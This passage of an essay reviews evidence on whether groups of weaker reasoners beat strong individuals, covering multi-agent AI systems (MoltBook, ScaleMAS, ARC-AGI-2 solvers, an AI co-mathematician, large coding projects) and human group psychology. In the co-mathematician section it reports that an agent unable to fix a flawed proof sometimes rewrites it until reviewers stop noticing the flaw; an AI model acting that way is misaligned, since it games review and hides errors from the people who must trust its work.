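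This is a clear reach gain, since a player who chooses moves at random would not beat a champion in any feasible number of games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, played far better chess than Stockfish, whereas the best models that learned by imitating weak players reached a rating of only about 1500. AlphaZero differed from those models in many ways, including size and the use of search, but it could also test whether a move that no teacher would have played led to a win.

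Paul Christiano compared this process to his own scheme in a 2017 post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The search corresponds to the group of helpers, and training the network corresponds to training a model to imitate the group. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed using the combined solutions to easier subproblems as the training signal for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly.

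In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the comparison leaves out AlphaGo's "crisp formal loss function", which he credits with keeping the system aimed at winning. The rules of Go determine who won, so the program gets a reliable signal however strong it becomes.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary Go network that improves somewhat when it runs for longer. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, let it continue from there, and repeat the process. If the original network would eventually stop improving, this process only reaches that limit sooner. Without an outside measure of success, there is no signal for which changes would make the new network play better. He concludes that this kind of amplification works only if the system being amplified could become very capable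 by running for long enough.

His example assumes that the network has a limit, so it doesn't prove that groups of people or language models have one. But it explains why success at Go is weak evidence about open-ended reasoning. AlphaGo Zero could simulate the consequences of any move perfectly, play as many games as its computers allowed and learn the correct result of each. Proof checkers and software tests provide similar feedback for parts of mathematics and programming, but nothing comparable exists for choosing a research topic.

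### Does a reasoning model work like a group?

Automatic checks are also central to training reasoning models, although researchers dispute how much new ability this training adds. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that it teaches a single model to reason somewhat like a group.

They gave 8,262 problems in areas such as mathematics, science and logic to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to related models that hadn't had this training. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the chains of thought and counted four features of conversation: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling different views. After controlling for the problem and the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions and answers, and 21.3 points more likely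 to contain a change of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points. These features were also more common on harder problems.

Gemini also divided the text into voices with different personalities and areas of expertise. For one chemistry problem, it found five, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions. To test this method, the researchers gave Gemini transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person with two speakers and 69 per cent with four. Gemini can therefore often tell real people apart, but the test doesn't establish that the voices it finds in one model's reasoning correspond to separate processes inside that model.

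Two interventions tested whether the conversational style helps. In the first, Kim and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They identified a pattern in its internal activity that occurs with expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and tested the model on 1,024 puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

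Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped much less, raising the score about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a non-conversational one did. The large effect may have more to do with surprise than with conversation in general. The model also checked its results more often, and an "Oh!" might simply prompt it to look again. A program can easily check answers to these puzzles, so a few ordinary attempts at each might have raised the score just as much.

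In the second intervention, the researchers trained small models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly, and then trained them on the number puzzles with reinforcement learning. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B scored about 38 per cent when it had started with dialogues and 28 per cent when it had started with monologues. After 150 steps, Llama-3.2-3B scored 40 per cent with dialogues and about 18 per cent with monologues. This is better evidence that the form of the reasoning matters, because the problems and answers were the same.

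A Qwen model without either kind of preparation eventually caught up with the one that started with dialogues. The unprepared model was rewarded only for correct answers and the required format, yet it increasingly asked itself questions and considered conflicting approaches. Later in training it changed perspective less often again, as it needed fewer changes to reach an answer. Starting with dialogues seems to help a model learn faster, but these experiments don't show that it raises the limit of what the model can learn.

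Kim and colleagues claim that better reasoning comes from simulating a group, not just from longer computation. They connect this with theories that human reasoning is social. They don't take a position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion. They note that their training experiments used small models and simple tasks.

The distinction matters for whether many weak learners can become a strong one, because the voices share all of the model's weights and each can draw on everything written so far. If a fact is missing from the weights, changing voices won't supply it, and an error in the weights may also appear in the sceptic's lines. Separate copies of one model also share their weights and often make the same mistakes, but they start with separate chains of thought, while the voices alternate within a single one.

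The voices don't have to be independent to be useful. One may correct an arithmetic mistake another made, and each can build on earlier steps. This fits the theorem that one agent can imitate a communicating group by playing each member in turn. It may also help explain why teams of reasoning models often gain little over a single model with the same budget, since the single model's chain of thought already contains many of the questions and corrections a second copy would contribute.

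## Observations of large agent populations and working multi-agent systems

By 2026, millions of agents were meeting on a public network, and developers had built teams of agents for some of the hardest tests and for very large software projects. These cases involve larger groups and more difficult problems than most controlled experiments, but they are harder to interpret because almost none include an equal-budget comparison.

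### Two million agents on MoltBook

MoltBook is a social network of over two million AI agents, which write posts and comment on each other's. They run on OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model a memory and keeps it browsing, posting and replying. Nobody gives the agents a common task. In *Superminds Test*, Li and colleagues used MoltBook to find out whether collective intelligence appears by itself in a large enough population. They planted posts from accounts that looked like ordinary agents and didn't steer the discussions that followed.

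The posts tested three abilities:

- Joint reasoning: 2,158 posts each contained a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields.
- Combining information: 103 posts asked school-level maths questions, and other planted accounts supplied the necessary facts in separate comments. For example, a post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, while the comments gave her games per year and her points per game.
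- Basic interaction: 50 posts started counting and invited other agents to continue with the next number.

| Planted posts | Share with no reply | What the replies contained |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 98.4% | 111 comments on 35 posts, about three quarters of them superficial or irrelevant |
| Scattered facts | 90.3% | 17 comments, 12 attempts at an answer, 11 of them right |
| Counting | 70% | 17 comments, 6 of which continued the count correctly |

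On the hard questions, at least one comment contained the right answer 0.19 per cent of the time, and the discussion as a whole reached it 0.14 per cent of the time. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent. Many MoltBook agents run on these two models, so the network did far worse than some of its members would have done alone.

Most of this difference comes from questions that received no comments. On the 35 questions that got comments, at least one commenter was right about four, while GPT-5.2 was right about five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about seven. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

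Li and colleagues also tested whether the comments were useful as hints. They removed explicit answers and showed the rest to nine models along with the questions. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. The largest improvement was 8.6 percentage points, or three questions. Without hints, GPT-5.2's score differed by two questions between two runs on the same 35, so these results are very weak evidence either way.

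Engagement was also low on ordinary posts. The most popular ones attracted up to 9.8 different repliers on average, but their discussions averaged only about one and a half replies deep because agents usually didn't continue the exchange after reacting to a post.

Scale alone therefore did not produce collective intelligence on MoltBook, which is evidence against the prediction that general intelligence will emerge from agent networks simply because they grow. It isn't evidence that organised groups fail, because a MoltBook agent may never see a post and has no particular reason to reply, whereas a model given an exam question has to answer it. The results with scattered facts suggest that the agents could combine information but mostly didn't try, although the few that replied may have been unusually capable.

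Agents can also organise and cooperate without explicit instructions, as large numbers of them did in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026.

### A shared task and a searchable store

MoltBook's agents lacked a common task and a good way to find each other's useful work. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, tested ScaleMAS, a system that provides both. It is almost as loosely organised as MoltBook, with no coordinator, assigned roles or direct messages. Each agent can publish finished work to a shared store, search the store, or open an entry.

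A search returns only a limited number of entries, so the amount an agent reads each time doesn't grow with the size of the group. Entries rank higher when later work cites them and lose this advantage if the citations stop. Ranking by citations comes from web search, where links between pages help show which ones are worth reading.

Increasing the number of Qwen3.5-9B agents, which run on a small open model, from one to sixteen raised the score from 38.1 to 65.3 per cent on a test of research in a large collection of web documents, and from 24.0 to 56.0 per cent on formal mathematical proofs. On SWE-bench Verified, scores stopped improving after eight agents, and agents working separately also levelled off. Four ScaleMAS agents matched eight separate ones on that test with about half as many tokens.

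The largest gain was on a test that Qi and colleagues built themselves, in which agents looked for twenty contradictions planted in a collection of software documentation. One copy of Claude-5-Sonnet found 10.6 per cent of them on average, and eight copies found 57.5 per cent. This task suits groups very well, because different agents can find different contradictions and false reports are not penalised. Still, adding agents helped much more when they could choose what to read, as ScaleMAS allows. On an easier version of the test, debating teams of the small Qwen model never found more than 7 per cent of the contradictions, while sixteen of the same agents using ScaleMAS found 29.4 per cent.

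### Twenty-nine attempts at a visual puzzle

Other systems use a group on a problem that one model can attempt alone. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system that scored 72.9 per cent on puzzles Land hadn't seen, in results announced in February 2026. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how the system works.

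The system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. GPT-5.2 makes 21 of them, Gemini 3 makes seven and Claude Opus 4.5 makes one. In some attempts the model receives the grids as text, in some it receives them as a picture, and in others it writes a program to carry out the rule. If the early attempts agree strongly, the system stops after eight. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each proposes two answers. A points system picks the final two answers.

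GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9 per cent, 20 points less than Land's system, and cost $1.90 per puzzle. Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, partly because many calls failed and had to run again. The same money would have bought about twenty ordinary runs of GPT-5.2, but Land didn't test how well a good selector could choose among their answers.

He did publish a detailed breakdown for a public set of puzzles, with 167 grids to predict. At least one attempt was right for 144 of these (86 per cent), and the system got 128 right (77 per cent). A plain vote that submitted the two most common answers for each grid would have got about 120 right. Judging added about eight correct answers, so most of the advantage over GPT-5.2 probably came from making many varied attempts.

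Presenting puzzles in different ways helped. One puzzle involves magnifying a small region, and seven of ten picture-based attempts solved it, compared with one of eight text attempts and none of eleven programs. Only programs solved another puzzle, which requires tracing along a boundary. Slightly distorted pictures also worked better than exact ones. Land thinks the exact pictures may have led the models to read the cells one by one instead of looking for shapes.

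In seven cases, the judges selected a correct answer that a vote would have missed. On one puzzle, twelve attempts gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges identified that nearly all the attempts used the same basic rule but differed on what happens at the edge of the grid, so they used their two guesses to cover both possibilities.

But judges miss the same things the models miss. One puzzle has a key that matches symbols to colours, and in the test grid the key is reversed. In every early attempt, the models assumed it wasn't reversed, so the system stopped after eight attempts with a confident wrong answer. Land got better results using three copies of GPT-5.2 as judges than using three models from different companies, because GPT-5.2 was the best judge of the three.

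The most interesting case for a reach gain is a puzzle in which T-shaped arrows show how to recolour neighbouring rooms. None of the 29 attempts got it right, but a judge combined one attempt's reading of the rooms with other attempts' readings of the arrows and wrote a correct answer. One would hope to see this from a group that reasons together. However, the judges wrote new answers 17 times and produced only one additional success, and 29 failures aren't enough to show that GPT-5.2 could never have solved the puzzle alone.

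### A team for research mathematics

Google's AI co-mathematician divides work among agents instead of having them repeat it. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a coordinator that agrees on goals with a mathematician and then starts several lines of work. Each line has its own coordinator, which can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. The agents keep their results in shared files, including records of failed approaches. An agent can't mark its code as finished until the tests pass and a reviewing agent accepts it, and a line of work isn't complete until every reviewer approves its report.

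In May 2026 the team reported that its system had solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account by one of the contributors, describes the Tier 4 problems as ones that a professional mathematician would work on or might give to an advanced postdoc. Epoch entered the problems itself, and the developers couldn't see them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the system is based on, scored 19 per cent.

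This is a much larger relative gain than Land's, but the budgets were again unequal. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, while Epoch's standard test sets one. The co-mathematician also had different tools. On a tiling problem from an internal test, it turned the question into a logic puzzle and gave it to a standard solver, while the single models attempted a much harder theoretical argument. A single agent with the same tools, files and time might have done the same.

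The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved in Epoch's tests and failed two that at least one other system had solved. Whether the three are reach gains depends on how Gemini 3.1 Pro would do on them with hundreds of attempts, and nobody reported testing that.

Its work with mathematicians gives a better idea of what the agents contribute to each other. Marc Lackenby used it on an open question about whether every finite group has a description in which each rule is needed to keep the group finite. One line of work tried to disprove this and found examples that seemed to support a negative answer. A reviewing agent then noticed a method that could prove the opposite, and the coordinator changed direction. A reviewer found a gap in the resulting proof, and Lackenby saw how to fill it, which settled the question.

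The reviewers improved the work, but an expert had to finish it. Zheng and colleagues also warn that an agent unable to repair a flawed argument sometimes keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. More rounds of review then make the mistake harder for people to find too.

### Large software projects

Software development suits multi-agent systems because the work often divides into files and tests can check the results. One of the largest examples is the rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate more than 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. The work cost around $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers about a year. He works at Anthropic,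 which makes Claude and owns Bun.

For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the new code released memory that another library was still using.

None of the code worked when the agents first finished writing it. They fixed it by running Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, and working through the failures. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448, and monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When they made the same kind of mistake repeatedly, he changed their instructions. Early on, for example, he had to ban commands that some agents were running because they interfered with other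 agents' unfinished work. The finished version passed all the tests but introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed.

The old program already specified what almost every part of the new one had to do. The agents had to understand a lot of code, but they didn't have to invent a new kind of program. Running 64 copies at once mainly made the job much faster. One copy working through the files in turn might also have finished it.

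Writing a program from scratch leaves more for the agents to decide. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project from early 2026 in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. With no coordinator, each agent chose its own task and claimed it by leaving a file with the task's name, so that the others would pick something else. After two weeks and nearly $20,000, the compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a working version of the Linux operating system. On ordinary PCs, it still needed an existing compiler, GCC, to compile the code for one early stage of startup.

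Carlini didn't intervene while the agents worked, but he put most of his effort into the tests. He says the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. The tests also made it possible to divide the work. When the agents first tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have.

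Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault was probably in that selection, so different agents could look for different faults. This method divided the problem, but it required an existing correct compiler to compare against.

A better model mattered more than a larger team. Carlini had given the same project to earlier versions of Claude. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any big real project. Even Opus 4.6 reached a limit, where fixing one thing frequently broke another. The programs its compiler produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off.

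Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed but concluded that automating coding makes the design and long-term care of a project more important.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran an even larger team of hundreds of agents, which spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Willison (2026) explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that planning agents created the tasks, workers carried them out, and a judging agent decided after each cycle whether the project was finished. This shows that hundreds of agents can keep adding to one project without stalling it. The line count only measures how much code they wrote, though, and a good browser might need less.

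### Months of progress or a lasting difference?

Later single models soon overtook both of the systems that had set records on difficult tests.

| Test | Team of agents | Strongest underlying model alone | Later single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 72.9% (Land's system, February 2026) | 52.9% (GPT-5.2) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 48% (AI co-mathematician, May 2026) | 19% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, corrected set) |

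Land had submitted his system in December 2025, so its lead lasted at most seven months. The co-mathematician's lead lasted at most four months. The FrontierMath scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the benchmark in June 2026 and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. Some of the co-mathematician's failures may have been on faulty problems, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 50 points.

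In these two cases, orchestration gave a gain equal to some months of model progress. A forecaster could treat such systems as an early view of what one model will soon do alone, probably for less money. But the cases do not show that enough copies of an older model can replace a newer one. Nobody has shown that a bigger team of GPT-5.2 agents would have reached 92.5 per cent, and Land's records suggest it would not have, since all 29 attempts were wrong on about one grid in seven. He found that many of these puzzles needed a long series of steps that each depended on the last.

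Orchestration could still have lasting value if a team of the newest models always outperforms the newest single model, even though each particular team is soon out of date. Land expects the gap to narrow as models improve. These two tests can no longer settle the question, because when a single model already scores over 90 per cent, a team has very little room to do better. Settling it will require harder problems, with the single model given as much computation as the team.

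It is also getting harder to say what counts as a single model. A product sold under one name may make many attempts internally and return only the best. Google says Gemini Deep Think explores several ideas in parallel, xAI says Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents on the same question, and OpenAI says GPT-5 pro uses parallel computation.

Leaderboards can hide this. Land compares his system with two "standalone" models that scored about 54 per cent. But one was Gemini 3 Pro running inside another company's system for refining answers, and the other was GPT-5.2 Pro, the successor to GPT-5 pro. His system's 20-point lead over ordinary GPT-5.2 is a cleaner comparison. The later scores are open to the same doubt, because if GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra makes parallel attempts before it answers, it is also a team, and that accounts for part of its lead over the older ones.

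## Studies of human groups and of exceptional individuals

For about a century, psychologists have studied whether people think better in groups. Their more careful experiments compare a group with the best of the same number of people working separately. These experiments can show whether people who are all able to follow an argument reach answers together that none of them would reach alone, and why they often don't. They can't show that a group produces general reasoning from members who lack it, because every participant already has general human intelligence.

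### Groups that outdo their best member

Some of the clearest successes come from a puzzle that Laughlin, Bonner and Miner (2002) introduced in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on Letters-to-Numbers problems*. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the result in letters. The solver then guesses the value of one letter and learns whether the guess is right. The solver tries to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible.

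Adding two letters usually reveals little about the code, but adding all ten reveals much more, because the digits from 0 to 9 always add up to 45. If the experimenter answers "DH", then D must be 4 and H must be 5. Thinking of this takes some insight, but anyone who can add can check that it works.

In a follow-up with the same main title, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) gave two such puzzles to students working alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three or more needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, and they proposed more complex sums. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Jarrett (2006), in *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*, reports that 760 students took part and that pairs did no better than the better of two people working alone.

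Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found much the same with 90 students. Trios averaged 6.7 trials. The researchers also sorted the students who had worked alone into sets of three, and the best in each set averaged 8.5 trials, the second best 9.9 and the third 10.6. Pairs averaged 8.9, the same as the better of two individuals.

The trios chose more informative sums, which made it possible to work out 1.64 letters per trial, compared with 1.18 for the best individuals. Trios also seemed to make better use of a skilled member than pairs did. Trios in which one person could solve a school algebra problem did well, while pairs with one such person did no better than pairs with none. But there were only ten trios in the study, and only four of this kind.

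These groups beat their best member, but this isn't a reach gain, because some students solved the same puzzle alone with a few more trials. Counting trials also ignores thinking time. Three people discussing a sum spend about three times as many person-minutes on it as one person working for the same period, and Wiley and Jensen didn't test how well one student would do with three times as long to plan each trial.

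Psychologists explain such results by what they call demonstrability. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) set out four conditions under which a single correct member should be able to win over a group:

- The members agree on a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, that settles what counts as correct.
- They have enough information to solve the problem.
- Those who are wrong understand enough to recognise the right answer when they see it.
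- Whoever is right has the ability, motivation and time to show why.

Many important problems don't meet these conditions. Meikle (2022) argues that the original definition of demonstrability doesn't suit lasting teams whose members have different expertise and work on complex tasks with many parts. The University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) reports that demonstrability had gone largely unmeasured and describes a new 12-item questionnaire for rating a team's task.

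Groups do less well when the right answer is harder to demonstrate. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four tried to infer a rule from examples. They found the correct rule only about as often as the second-best of four individuals, but they were as good as the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence contradicted. One counterexample is enough to refute a rule, but a member with the right rule may be unable to prove it because other rules can fit the same examples.

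### Discussion and the selection task

The best-known case of discussion improving reasoning involves a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Many choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

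Moshman and Geil gave this task to students in 1998. Trouche, Sander and Mercier report in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014) that 70 to 80 per cent solved it when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of people working alone.

Part of this improvement requires no new reasoning, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can already solve the task. Moshman and Geil's groups had five or six members. If one person in ten can solve the task alone, 41 to 47 per cent of such groups will contain a solver. If one in five can, 67 to 74 per cent will. The groups did better than the first range but only slightly better than the second, so the evidence that they beat their best member depends on how hard the task was for those particular students.

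Later data are more direct. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, analyse 500 online discussions of the selection task from the DeliData collection. The paper that introduced the collection reports that in 43.8 per cent of the groups that ended with the right answer, no member had found it alone beforehand. This is what one would expect from a reach gain. But each person had tried the task alone only once before the discussion, and some might have solved it on a second solo attempt.

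Discussion could also work merely because groups follow whoever sounds most certain. To test this, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students three short problems, such as finding the price of a ball that costs a dollar less than a bat when the two together cost $1.10. (The correct answer is 5 cents, though 10 is tempting.) Each student then read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident that person had been.

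Students who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched to it 45 per cent of the time, and no student who was right switched to a wrong answer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model of debate, further discussion at these rates would bring everyone to the right answer. This prediction is optimistic because people who resist one good argument may also resist the next. Still, unlike the students, the copies of language models argued each other out of correct answers.

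Confidence matters more in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues cite a study by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, and seven of 12 pairs still did when it was wrong. In another study they cite, the only person in a group with the right answer sometimes didn't mention it because they weren't sure.

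Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose in *Why do humans reason?* that discussion helps because reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to judge the arguments others produce. People are biased towards their own side when they argue, so a person who reasons alone mostly finds support for a first guess. They judge other people's arguments more strictly. In a later review, Mercier concludes that reasoning gives better results when there is more disagreement, because people then spend more of their effort evaluating arguments. This theory explains the selection task results well, but the experiments would support discussion on such problems even if the evolutionary explanation were wrong.

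In separate chapters, Sperber and Mercier (*Reasoning as a social competence*) and Moshman state that groups sometimes reason better than any of their members. Moshman adds that groups can be less rational than their members, depending on their size, their circumstances and how they function.

Experiments with less able reasoners are the most relevant to weak learners, and their results are mixed. Trouche and colleagues found that ten-year-olds in groups adopted the right answer when one of them had it, and that many could then solve similar problems alone. *Two Wrongs May Make a Right ... If They Argue Together!* (Schwarz, Neuman and Biezuner, 2000) describes pairs of students who misunderstood decimal fractions in different ways. Arguing sometimes led at least one student in a pair to the correct understanding. However, Wiley and Jensen cite an experiment on creative problems in which pairs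 with little relevant knowledge did worse than predicted from how often such people succeed when working alone. Pairs with one knowledgeable member and one who knew little did better than predicted, apparently because expertise can fix a person's attention on the wrong approach.

### Losses in groups

In the 1880s, Maximilien Ringelmann, the French agricultural engineer after whom Bertalanič and Fortuna named their law, measured how hard men pulled on a rope. A man pulling alone averaged about 85 kilograms. In groups of seven, each man contributed about 65 kilograms, and in groups of fourteen, about 61. Fourteen men therefore pulled only about ten times as hard as one.

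The psychologist Ivan Steiner called such shortfalls process losses in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). A group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus what it loses through poor coordination and reduced motivation. In Ringelmann's case, the men may have pulled at slightly different moments, or each may have tried less hard because the others were there.

Later experimenters separated these causes by deceiving their participants. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked people to shout as loudly as they could. In real groups of six, each person produced about 36 per cent as much sound as when shouting alone. People who shouted alone but believed that five others were joining in produced about 74 per cent. The second result must be due to reduced effort, now known as social loafing, since they had nobody to coordinate with.

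Laziness doesn't affect copies of a model, but Steiner's distinction between kinds of task applies to any group. On an additive task, such as rope pulling, a group's potential is the sum of its members' efforts. On a disjunctive task, such as a puzzle that one member can solve for everyone, the group's potential is the ability of its best member. On a conjunctive task, everyone has to succeed, so the weakest member sets the limit, and each extra member adds another chance of failure, as each extra step does in a long calculation.

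Process losses occur even in generating ideas, a task that seems easy to share. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block compared groups of four who brainstormed together with sets of four who worked separately. The separate workers produced almost twice as many ideas, not counting duplicates. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) found that much of the loss in brainstorming groups comes from having to wait while someone else speaks.

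Groups also fail to pool what they know. Stasser and Titus began to study this in 1985 with a test in which the facts favouring the best option are scattered among the members. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi later gave the same kind of test to language models. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 human studies and found that groups with scattered facts were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had every fact.

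### Is there a general factor of group intelligence?

Some groups may avoid such losses better than others, whatever they are working on. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor called g. *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports the same pattern in groups of two to five, with 699 people in total, and calls the factor c.

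*High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that the factor c accounted for 43 per cent of the variation across the group tasks and correlated at 0.52 with performance on a separate, more complex task. It correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average IQ and 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group. Groups scored higher on c when members took more equal turns speaking, when more of them were women, and when they were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

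A correlation of 0.15 means average IQ explains only about 2 per cent of the differences between groups. If this is right, a well-run group of ordinary people should usually beat a badly run group of clever ones, which would suggest that good organisation can help make up for weak members.

Bates and Gupta (2016) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Smart groups of smart people*. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences in group performance. Bates and Gupta therefore see no need for a separate group factor.

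The choice of tasks probably explains part of this disagreement. Bates and Gupta relied heavily on problems from ordinary intelligence tests, whereas the original battery also included brainstorming, negotiation and moral dilemmas. Rowe and colleagues cite a review which found that a single factor fits well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, but that tasks involving planning, conflict or creativity need several. Averaging also makes the effect of IQ harder to detect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15, the average scores of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only 8.7, so a study needs many groups.

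The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), supports the group factor, c. It combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. How a group worked together best predicted its collective intelligence, followed by the skill of its members. Rowe and colleagues report that the average correlation between two tasks was 0.27 and that c explained 44 per cent of the variation.

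Groups that do well on one task tend to do well on another, but the tendency is modest, and weaker than the 44 per cent figure suggests. If a battery has five tasks and every pair has a correlation of 0.27, the largest factor explains about 42 per cent of the variation. It would explain 20 per cent even if the tasks were uncorrelated.

Rowe and colleagues also object that the 22 studies all came from the same research group and used its online tests. Most of the published studies that the analysis left out conflict with its conclusions. By the end of 2019, no independent attempt had fully reproduced the factor, and most studies on either side were too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes one of the failed attempts, which tested groups that met online.

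More recent work has moved away from a single factor. In their own experiment with 85 students in 29 groups, Rowe and colleagues found that two factors fitted the data better than one. Individual and collective intelligence predicted the marks for students' group assignments about equally well, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.47. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies and now favour a hierarchical model with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

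This dispute concerns why some groups do better than others. A group with a high c may still do worse than its best member working alone, so the existence of c wouldn't show that groups can reason better than their best members.

### Crowds against a chess champion

In two famous chess games, much larger groups played against one exceptional person. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played White against "the World" on a Microsoft website. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

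The crowd had a lot of expert help. Microsoft appointed four strong young players to recommend moves, and voters could read their analysis and use chess programs before voting. One of the four, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, suggested a new idea on the tenth move that made the game unusually complicated. She worked with other contributors, including grandmasters, to organise a growing body of analysis, and the voters followed her advice for much of the game. Kasparov later revealed that he had been reading the World's public discussion.

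Voting also hurt the World late in the game, when Krush's recommendation for move 58 didn't appear in time and voters chose a weaker move. A plurality of tens of thousands of voters could choose well among moves that strong players had already examined, but it was much less reliable without their guidance.

In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in the world, played more than 143,000 people on Chess.com. They used Chess960, which makes memorised openings largely useless, and again had 24 hours per move. The World forced a draw after 32 moves by checking Carlsen's king repeatedly. The year before, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of nearly 70,000 on the same site. Chess.com bans engine help in such games, but the ban is hard to enforce when so many people are playing at home. By then, even a free program on a phone was far stronger than Carlsen, so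 just a few cheats with persuasive suggestions could have helped the whole team.

A typical voter playing alone would have had almost no chance of drawing with Carlsen, so the crowd played far above the level of its average member. The draw doesn't show whether the crowd played better than its strongest member, because strong players often draw when they have a day for every move, and nobody tested that member alone against Carlsen under the same conditions. Three games are also too few to show whether crowds are getting better, especially since the rules, the champions and the amount of help differed.

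### Does science depend on a few people?

Science is the largest example of people building on each other's reasoning. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset claimed in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science has advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. He thought specialisation lets people of ordinary ability make useful discoveries in a narrow field by following established methods. If he was right, many limited reasoners can together make advances that people usually credit to geniuses.

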